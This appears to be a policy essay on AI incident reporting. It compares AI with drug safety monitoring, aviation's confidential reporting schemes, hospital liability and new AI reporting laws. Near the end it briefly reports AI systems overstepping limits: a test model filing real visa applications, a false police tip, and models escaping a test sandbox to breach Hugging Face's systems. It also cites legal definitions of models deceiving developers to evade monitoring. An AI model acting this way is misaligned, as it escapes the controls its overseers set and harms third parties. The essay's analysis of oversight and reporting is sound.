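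Withdrawals were also slow. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reactions to newer drugs were reported sooner, but withdrawals did not follow those reports any faster. Countries also disagreed on which drugs to withdraw. Of the 462 drugs, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country.

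Some of this delay is easier to criticise in hindsight. Onakpoya's team studied only withdrawn drugs, for which the first report looks like an obvious warning. Many first reports about other drugs came to nothing. A judge deciding when notice began, as Mustill did for shipyard noise, would usually find the first report too early and the withdrawal too late. The date when a regulator posted the signal or changed the label would often be better.

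### Whether doctors changed what they prescribed

Researchers had published at least 49 studies of FDA warnings by late 2010, covering 16 drugs or classes of drug. Some warnings had a large and immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none. When the FDA advised closer monitoring of patients, doctors tended to prescribe less of the drug, and monitoring rose only slightly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to other patients. Repeated warnings had more effect than single ones, mainly on new prescriptions.

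Even these findings may be too favourable. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that many evaluations only compare prescribing before and after a warning. If doctors were already prescribing the drug less, this comparison includes a decline that would have happened without the warning. An interrupted time series accounts for this by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring the departure from it. Studies that use this method tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

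In the Spanish region of Valencia, doctors were prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain unrelated to cancer, which was outside its approved use. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* found that a national safety warning did not reduce these prescriptions, but two regional programmes that reviewed patients' medication did. The second programme, which also made such prescriptions harder to issue, brought a steadier fall, but prescribing gradually rose again after it ended.

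Use of a common class of antidepressants fell temporarily in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom during periods of heavy press coverage of the drugs' risks, according to *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*. Overall use still doubled in ten years.

A hospital that learns its AI note-taking tool adds doses might email the doctors and ask them to read notes carefully. The drug evidence suggests that the doctors would do so for a few weeks. The hospital could instead make the software hold back any dose until a doctor has confirmed it. This is more like the Valencia hurdles, and would probably work for as long as the hospital left it switched on. Hoffman and his co-authors, drawing on other studies of FDA alerts, say that warnings work best when they are specific and repeated, and when they offer an alternative. AI suppliers could follow that advice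 at little cost.

### Whether patients were better off

The evidence on health is much thinner. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* found that the rate of harmful events among users of a diabetes drug appeared to fall after an official warning in November 2007. But prescriptions had been dropping since May, so the researchers could not tell whether the warning had made any difference.

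Loperamide, a diarrhoea remedy that some people take in huge doses for an opioid effect, is a more encouraging case. The FDA issued warnings, changed the label and limited package sizes. *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022* describes a strong reversal in the rising rate of deliberate misuse. There was less evidence of a change among small children who took the tablets by accident. The study could not prove that the FDA's actions caused the improvement. If they did, the smaller packages may have helped more than the warnings.

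Warnings can also do harm. Varenicline helps people stop smoking, and the FDA began warning in 2007 that some users had reported depression and suicidal thoughts. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that use of the drug fell by 38% in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and suggested that this may have harmed public health. A smoker who avoids varenicline because of a suspected risk may keep smoking, which is known to be dangerous. In 2016 the FDA removed its most prominent warning about the drug's psychiatric effects, after a large trial found that the risk was lower than the agency had feared.

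The most heated dispute is over antidepressants for young people. The FDA issued an advisory in 2003, put its most serious warning on the label in 2005 and extended it to young adults in 2007. These warnings were based on clinical trials, not spontaneous reports. The trials found suicidal thinking and behaviour about twice as often in children taking the drugs as in those taking a placebo, but no suicides, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*.

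The FDA wanted its warnings about pediatric antidepressants to make doctors monitor patients more closely. In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and judged 11 of them well designed enough to rely on. Howell, in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, summarises the findings as less mental health care, more poisonings with psychiatric drugs and more suicides. According to HMP Global Learning Network, only one study had examined whether doctors monitored patients more closely. Soumerai concluded that keeping the warnings may do more harm than good.

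*Duty to Warn* argues instead that the warnings worked as intended, because doctors prescribed more cautiously and young people with newly diagnosed depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy. It adds that prescribing returned to its earlier level within five years. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, complain that critics of the warnings misleadingly used studies comparing trends across whole populations. Such studies cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment.

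There is strong evidence that treatment fell for a time, and both sides largely accept this. The evidence that the fall caused deaths is weaker, but serious enough that nobody should assume a warning does no harm. Likewise, a hospital that switches off its AI note-taking tool after one alarming report should check whether tired doctors typing their own notes make more mistakes than the tool did.

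### Rofecoxib: a common illness hides the harm

Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, under the name Vioxx in 1999. A trial published the following year found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking it as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA added the findings to the label in 2002. Another trial, testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo, and Merck then withdrew the drug in September 2004.

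Spontaneous reports were badly suited to finding rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. In the last trial, about 15 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug for a year had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 8 of every 1,000 on placebo. A doctor with fifty such patients would have seen one of these events about every sixteen months with the drug and every two and a half years without it. No doctor could notice that difference, and no one suspects a painkiller when an older patient has a heart attack. Jaundice in a healthy young woman is far more likely to prompt a report.

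Even if doctors had reported every heart attack in a patient taking rofecoxib, the reports could not have shown how many heart attacks the same patients would have had without the drug, because that requires a comparison group. Doctors who wanted early notice of the danger had to rely on the trial published in 2000 and their own judgment of Merck's explanation.

### What Sentinel adds

In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that would actively look for drug risks. The result, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and some medical records, and covered 405 million patients by October 2025, according to the Sentinel Initiative. The insurers keep their own data. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains that the insurers convert it to a common format, run a program that the centre sends them and return only summary results.

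Sentinel has the denominator that FAERS lacks, because the claims show who received a drug. If the claims showed 100 hospital admissions for the reaction among 50,000 people taking the drug with a PRR of 10, and 80 among 50,000 similar people taking an alternative, the risk ratio would be 1.25. That might justify a line on the label, but not the alarm that a figure of 10 would cause.

Sentinel works best together with reports. After FDA staff came across a published account of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker, they used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often this happened to them. They then used those results, along with evidence from FAERS and poison centres, to change the labels of all beta-blockers. Sentinel can also clear a drug. Early data from a pregnancy registry had suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, which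 treat excessive sleepiness, might cause heart defects in babies, but two Sentinel analyses found no association.

Sentinel System (2024) reported that the FDA judged the core part of Sentinel insufficient for 197 of the 330 safety concerns it considered between 2016 and 2021, often because insurance claims lack clinical detail. A claim may record that a patient had a blood test but not the result. None of the four Sentinel assessments that Dhodapkar's team found supported the FDA's decision.

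Sentinel has not replaced doctors' suspicions as a source of new signals either. Since 2022 the FDA has used it to search for unexpected reactions to widely used drugs. Most of the reactions it found were already known, such as nausea with semaglutide, and the agency closed the two alerts it formally investigated. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% of which were based on epidemiological data.

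### How far the comparison with AI holds

A tablet of rofecoxib sold in 2004 contained the same molecule as one sold in 1999, so a five-year-old report about it was still relevant. But the developer of the hospital's note-taking tool may have replaced the underlying model twice since last year's report of an added dose, and the fault may or may not remain. Six years from first report to withdrawal would be longer than most AI models stay in use.

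Pharmacies and insurers record nearly every prescription in order to process payment. No outside body keeps a similar record of how often clinics use an AI tool or what they use it for. Developers' logs often contain that information, so the denominator for an incident rate may exist even though a hospital or a court cannot see it.

Drug reports also come largely from people with some training, or through manufacturers that employ staff to process them. FAERS codes each reaction with a term from a standard medical dictionary. The public AI records depend on journalists and volunteers, who describe the same error in different words. A PRR for "added dose" calculated from those records would mostly measure which failures made the news.

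AI errors are in one respect easier to investigate than drug reactions. A doctor usually cannot give a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the jaundice returns. A hospital that has kept the recording of a consultation can compare it with the note, and can run the recording through the tool a hundred times to see how often the error recurs. A single well-documented AI report can therefore be stronger evidence than a single drug report, provided that the supplier still offers the same version of the tool.

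Other AI failures would be as hard to spot as the harm from rofecoxib. Suppose a tool that sorts emergency patients sends slightly too many people with chest pain to the back of the queue. Some of them have heart attacks while they wait, but some always did, so no nurse has a reason to blame the software. The hospital would have to check its own patients' outcomes, as with the inflated risk estimates that Babic and colleagues imagined.

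## Does liability discourage reporting?

If a hospital compares its AI notes with recordings of the consultations and documents a dozen doses that the AI added, an injured patient's lawyer may later obtain the document. A developer that searches its logs runs the same risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise both of them not to look. If enough organisations took that advice, a rule meant to make people learn from incident reports would reduce the number of reports, especially from the organisations that know the most about AI failures.

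McGregor thinks liability already discourages reporting. He had hoped that companies would share incident data widely, since they have the engineers and operating knowledge to explain a failure. In June 2026, eight years after he began work on the AI Incident Database, he said they had not and blamed liability. A claimant's lawyer most wants to find a detailed, honest account of what went wrong, and a court can order a company to hand it over. He pointed to a jury verdict against Meta and Google that March over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Hoefer (2026) raises the same problem in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A candid report may record when a company discovered a fault and what its engineers knew, which helps a plaintiff as much as a safety team.

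McGregor knows the field unusually well, but he doesn't estimate how many reports companies have withheld, and companies may stay silent for reasons other than liability, such as fear of bad publicity or reluctance to help competitors. He says many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without labeling anything a harm. A court can usually order a company to produce those too, so using a different name gives the company little protection.

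In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane considers the earlier decision of whether to look for a fault at all. People are bad at guessing how an AI system will fail because its errors are often unlike human ones. In one experiment, for example, Anthropic's Claude stocked an office vending machine with metal cubes. Testing can reveal such tendencies, and the developer is best placed to do it. But an accident is easier to call unforeseeable when less is known about the system, and Rane argues that developers currently have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or publish the results.

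McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. The hospital might then get a safer tool without ever learning that the old one added doses. Rane wants developers of closed systems to have a duty to investigate how their systems behave and explain the results to outsiders, so the hospital could read the test results and decide whether to keep using the tool.

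### Protecting the reporter without excusing the reader

The objection that liability discourages reporting is about the organisation that writes the report. In the original example, one hospital reported an added dose eight months before another hospital's patient was harmed. The law could forbid the first hospital's own patient from using that report to sue it, but allow the second hospital's patient to use it to show that the second hospital had been warned. The first hospital would then have less to fear from reporting, and the second would still have to explain why it ignored a warning.

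The rule that kept the aviation board's recommendations out of the Tesla trial goes further than this, because it protected Tesla as the recipient of the warnings rather than their author.

A narrower rule would protect the report but not the underlying facts. If the reporting hospital later injured another patient in the same way, that patient could still question the nurses or obtain the supplier's emails. If the facts were protected too, a hospital could file a report, change nothing, and claim that patients injured later could not use those facts to prove it knew about the problem.

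Removing names is another way to protect reporters, but it can make a report less useful as notice. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), when the US scheme for reporting aviation hazards began in 1976, its organisers won the industry's support partly by deleting the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft from the database. An AI record that did the same would lack the first fact on Judge Bloom's list. A hospital can stay anonymous in a report that gives the product and version, but a developer cannot, because the product identifies it. A developer would therefore need a rule about how courts may use the report, and even that would not protect it from losing customers who read about the fault.

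### How the NASA scheme works

The US Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975, after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them, so NASA, which couldn't, took over the reports the next year. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using a report made to NASA to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no recorded violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

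One early report to NASA shows how withholding a reporter's name protects the reporter and still warns others. A pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet, and then a controller directed him over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. The FAA did not need either pilot's name to understand the danger, and after the second report it could hardly have claimed that it had not been warned.

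However, the waiver covers penalties from the regulator and does not stop an injured passenger from suing an airline. The scheme's history is therefore better evidence of how fear of punishment affects reporting than of how fear of damages does.

### What happened when aviation rules changed

Aviation authorities have granted, narrowed and withdrawn protection for people who report incidents. The table's American entries are based on Eisenbraun. Its Danish entries are based on *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen 2007), a presentation by a director at Denmark's aviation regulator, and on work by GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists.

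| Change | What happened to reports | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA withdrew immunity from a near-miss scheme that ran from 1968 to 1971 | They fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme | Pilots distrusted how the FAA used the data |
| NASA took over the FAA's programme in 1976 | They rose about tenfold | Pilots' organisations began to support the programme |
| The FAA narrowed the immunity in 1979 | They grew greatly over the following decades | Each person involved now had to file a separate report to be protected |
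| Denmark's regulator had to disclose reports in 1997 | In 1998 there were half as many as in 1996 | Airlines' anger at the regulator |
| Denmark protected reporters by law in 2001 | Air traffic controllers' reports of aircraft getting too close rose from 15 to between 40 and 50 in a year | Failing to report became an offence |

All five comparisons are between one period and another, without a control group. They mostly fit what the objection predicts, but none isolates the effect of immunity.

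The tenfold rise under NASA is especially hard to attribute to immunity, because the FAA's own programme had apparently offered a waiver in 1975. The main differences were that NASA received the reports and that pilots' organisations now recommended taking part. An AI company might likewise be more willing to report a failure to a research body than to a regulator, even if the legal protection were the same.

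Danish controllers filed 980 reports of all kinds in the first year of the new law, up from 15 the year before, a much larger rise than the one in the table. EUROCONTROL's *Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005) warns against comparing those totals, because the law also made controllers report events that they had never had to report before. The roughly threefold rise in reports of aircraft getting too close is a fairer comparison, because those reports were compulsory in both years. Pilots' reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

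Even the threefold rise had several possible causes. Controllers who reported within 72 hours were safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. It also became an offence to reveal a reporter's identity or to fail to report. The controllers' employer briefed all of them on the new system and promised feedback on their reports. A country that copied only the immunity might see a much smaller rise.

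The reports seem to have been useful. They revealed a problem with private pilots straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003 and fell to 9 in 2006. The total number of reports stayed at around 3,700 a year, so the fall was probably not just due to pilots reporting less.

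The American dispute of 1979 shows how immunity can hinder enforcement. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, said immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond wanted to end the immunity, but pilots and members of Congress objected, and the FAA settled for protecting only the person who filed the report instead of everyone involved.

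Reports to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System increased after its protection for reporters was narrowed. Before the change, it received about 5,000 reports a year. AOPA, a pilots' association, puts the 2017 total at 94,302, and the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Some of that growth must come from more air traffic and easier filing, and some may come from several people reporting the same event. Still, people evidently keep reporting without the broadest possible immunity.

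According to AOPA, about 42% of the reports involve no broken rule, so many of the people who file them have no penalty to escape. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* also lists reasons for silence other than fear of prosecution. People worry about looking unprofessional or about bringing their superiors unwelcome news, and immunity from lawsuits would do little to ease either worry.

### Hospitals and the fear of lawsuits

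The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts of errors to patient safety organisations, which study them and can share the lessons without identifying anyone. Patients generally cannot obtain a report or analysis that a hospital prepared for this purpose, or use it in court. They can still obtain their medical records and other original documents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law already required.

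If a hospital used this system after its AI tool added a dose, the patient could still get the note and the recording. The hospital's analysis of why the doctor missed the mistake would probably stay private. If the patient safety organisation then warned other hospitals about the tool, those hospitals would have actual notice. This arrangement is close to the compromise the US Supreme Court reached over road safety records in *Pierce County v. Guillen*.

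The Act's effect on reporting is hard to measure. It applied nationwide, so researchers cannot compare states with and without the privilege. Counting the reports that patient safety organisations receive would not measure the effect either, because hospitals may have recorded the same errors internally before the Act.

In *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (2006), Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 doctors and got similar answers in the two countries, although patients sue doctors much less often in Canada. If fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle to disclosure, Canadian doctors should have been more open. Almost all the doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, and the researchers suggested that medical culture might be a bigger barrier than the threat of a lawsuit. But the doctors were describing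 their own honesty, and telling a patient is different from writing a report that strangers can read.

Being open may not lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation when its care had been at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. The hospitals were also offering money and an explanation to patients they knew, which developers that publish incident reports usually don't do.

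### Reasons to investigate anyway

The legal reply to the objection is that ignorance often does not protect a company from liability. *Stokes* requires employers to keep up with developing knowledge, and *Borel* requires manufacturers to test their products. A developer that receives ten complaints about added doses cannot escape liability by declining to open them.

That reply is weaker in practice than in theory. A patient who has the developer's investigation can prove what the developer knew. Without it, the patient has to persuade a jury that a careful developer would have investigated and found the fault, which takes experts and money.

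An example with invented figures shows when the difference matters. Suppose a developer expects its tool to injure four patients a year if it does nothing about the complaints, and each patient's claim is worth $1 million. Without a written investigation, each patient has a one-in-four chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay $1 million a year. A written investigation raises that chance to three in four.

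| What the developer does | Injuries a year | Chance that each patient wins | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not investigate | 4 | 1 in 4 | $1 million |
| Investigates and prevents three injuries | 1 | 3 in 4 | $750,000 |
| Investigates and prevents two | 2 | 3 in 4 | $1.5 million |
| Investigates and changes nothing | 4 | 3 in 4 | $3 million |
| Investigates under a privilege and prevents two | 2 | 1 in 4 | $500,000 |

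With these figures, investigating saves the developer money only if the fix prevents more than two-thirds of the injuries. Liability therefore discourages investigation most when the developer doubts that it can fix what it finds, as developers of AI models often do. The example overstates the liability of a developer that acts promptly on its findings, because it would have a better defence and its patients would win less often. Courts could strengthen the reply by giving real credit for a prompt, sensible response. Rane similarly suggests legal presumptions that a developer could rebut by publishing full analyses of its system's behaviour or evidence of independent testing.

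Lawsuits can also uncover information that nobody reported. Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, surveyed more than 400 people responsible for risk, claims or quality in American health care. Many said their organisations learned from lawsuits about errors that internal reporting had missed. The respondents had some interest in presenting their hospitals as willing to learn, but their account is plausible because a claimant's lawyer has a strong motive to find out what happened, whether or not staff want to write it down.

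The best evidence that a duty to report can overcome the fear of lawsuits comes from medical device manufacturers. They have filed millions of reports required by law, even though patients can use those reports against them. Many were late or incomplete, so liability may still have affected what the companies wrote and when.

### How much of this applies to AI companies

The Danish figures are the best available evidence of how large the effect is. When reporters gained protection, pilots' reports rose by three-quarters and the comparable controllers' reports about tripled. Reports had earlier halved after the forced disclosure. Fear of punishment and exposure may therefore suppress roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the reports people would otherwise file. This range probably overstates the effect of immunity alone, because the Danish law also punished people for not reporting.

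The estimate fits a deployer's staff better than a developer. A nurse who reports giving the added dose, like a controller who reports letting two aircraft get too close, may be admitting a mistake that could cost them their job. A hospital can promise, without a new law, not to discipline staff for honest mistakes. A developer's managers are deciding whether to create evidence that many injured customers could use in lawsuits, and neither the NASA scheme nor the Danish law protected companies from such lawsuits. McGregor's account is plausible for that decision, but nobody has measured the effect.

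AI companies do sometimes disclose failures without such protection. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website when the practice version failed to load. The company had itself reported this to the government. Hoefer also describes a false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not detect it until late September, and the police criticised the delay. These disclosures were easier to make than an admission that a product had killed someone, but the second shows that reporting late also has consequences.

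Fear of bad publicity may discourage reporting as much as liability does. EUROCONTROL noted that the safest companies can at first look the least safe because they reveal more problems. A developer that published every added dose would look worse than a competitor that never checked for them. Hospitals can reduce that disadvantage by asking every supplier how it looks for errors and what it has found, and by treating an empty record as a reason to ask more questions.

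## What AI reporting laws collect and who can read it

Some governments now require AI developers to report serious failures. In July 2025, only China and the EU required this for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added a requirement, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these reports go to a regulator that does not publish them, so a hospital could not search them for problems with its AI tool. The main exception is reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, which are covered by an older US order.

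| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Could a deployer learn of a hazard from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | Developers; deployers must also tell the developer and the authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authorities and the European Commission | Only if the developer or an authority passes it on |
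| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Only if the developer or an authority passes it on |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; anyone else may | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services and officials it informs | Only in general terms, from a yearly summary |
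| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the largest models; anyone else may | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A state office and agencies it informs | Only in general terms, from a yearly summary starting in 2028 |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, and perhaps deployers; voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None that is binding | Affected parties, the government and the public | Yes, if the developer follows the advice to share information publicly |
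| H.R. 9333 (a bill) | Developers, researchers and others; voluntary | Flaws, even if nobody was harmed | None | Undecided | Yes, if the database is public |
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes with the automation in use at the time or just before | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some minor ones | The road safety regulator and the public | Yes |

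### The European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the largest general-purpose models. Under Article 73, the developer of a high-risk system must promptly notify national authorities of serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health. For example, if a high-risk tool mistakenly added a dose, the incident would count if a nurse gave the drug and the patient died, but not if the nurse noticed the mistake in time.

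Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system puts people at risk, it must report that too and suspend use, even if nobody has been hurt. A deployer that follows these rules will have a record of what it knew, which an injured person could later use to prove actual notice.

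Deployers get much less information back. A developer that finds its system breaks the Act's rules must correct the problem and, where applicable, inform deployers. But Article 73 does not require authorities to publish incident reports or send them to other users of the same system.

None of this helps anyone yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, if the hospital's note-taking tool counts as a medical device, its developer would report most injuries under the EU's medical device rules instead.

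The reporting duty for developers of the largest models is already in force. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, order corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. If the hospital's supplier built its tool on one of these models, the model's developer could report a fault to the AI Office without the supplier or the hospital knowing.

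### California and New York

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
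- the loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The added dose probably would not qualify, even if it killed the patient. The law does not define "loss of control", but a tool that makes a mistake while doing its assigned job is not obviously out of control. Most failures that a hospital, shop or law firm would want to know about probably would not qualify either.

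The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these four categories but shortens the main deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until its investigation is finished. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

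Both states also accept reports from the public, so a hospital could file one. The state offices must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review anyone else's.

Nobody can obtain the developers' reports through a public records request. Each state will instead give its governor and legislators a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. California's summaries start in 2027 and New York's start in 2028 under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026). Johnson (2025) points out that the public will not learn from California's summary which models were involved.

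An exemption from public records law does not make a report privileged in court. Neither state's reporting rules prevent a judge from ordering a developer to give an injured person its own copy. But the person would first have to sue and suspect that the report existed, which is difficult when the public summary contains no names.

The size threshold also leaves gaps. If a small supplier builds a dosing assistant on a small model whose weights are freely available, neither state's law requires anyone to report its failures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that developers cannot easily observe what happens when other people run such models, and calls for reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including deployers.

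### Federal guidance and bills

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Other laws sometimes apply. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data.

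In October 2026, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the organisation is affected. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, because the agencies treat those as instructed. A near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

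The note-taking tool's added dose does not fit this definition well either, because the tool made the error within its assigned task. The definition would fit better if the tool had been told only to draft notes but sent an order to the pharmacy. The order would then count as an incident under the guidance even if a pharmacist stopped it, but the state laws would not cover it.

The guidance matters to deployers mostly because it is itself a warning. It advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, to give them only the access they need, and to be able to stop them quickly. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but said it may also apply to deployers. Mr Justice Mustill dated shipyard employers' knowledge of the danger from noise from a government pamphlet, and a court could use this guidance similarly. A company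 that gave an agent unrestricted access to its network in 2027 would have trouble arguing that nobody had foreseen the danger.

The White House has asked for more than the guidance does. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government. That process would inform federal officials, but not necessarily deployers.

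The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9333, would help deployers more. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a national database of AI flaws that accepts voluntary reports. A revised version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone was harmed. A tendency to add doses could therefore qualify as a flaw before it injured a patient.

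In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the sponsors compare the plan with NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which they say organisations worldwide use to find and fix security weaknesses in software. Its entries normally identify the affected product and version, which a hospital needs to know. But H.R. 9333 does not guarantee the same for AI, because it leaves NIST and the groups it consults to work out when to make a flaw public.

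Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. It would require developers of designated models to report dangerous behaviour and some near misses to the Commerce Department within seven days. The public could not obtain the reports, and nobody could use them as evidence against the developer that filed them. An injured person could still sue using information from other sources. The bill would protect developers that file reports without excusing anyone who ignored a warning, but hardly any deployers would receive one.

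### Crash reports that anyone can read

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain driver-assistance features. The order covers operators as well as manufacturers, so a company that runs robotaxis built by someone else must also report. Under the 2025 version, companies must report serious crashes within five days.

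NHTSA publishes the individual entries in files that anyone can download. Each entry usually gives the company, the vehicle's make and model, the place, what the vehicle hit and how badly anyone was hurt. A city considering an automated shuttle can look up crashes involving the same model, and a court could reasonably expect it to. The city would have one official source to check, much like the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*, which could have picked up the government's weather forecasts.

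However, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Judge Bloom needed these facts, among others, when she compared earlier Tesla crashes. An entry without them can still justify a call to the manufacturer, but it may not show that the city's vehicles have the fault.

### The Hugging Face breach

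In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident looked like an obvious candidate for coverage under the new reporting laws.

| Regime | Did the breach trigger it? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the AI Office |
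| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because the rules were not in force |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it was not in force; the definition would probably have excluded it anyway |
| US guidance of October 2026 | It fits the definition of a control incident, but the guidance came later and is voluntary |
| H.R. 9333 | No, because it is only a bill; it would have allowed a voluntary report |

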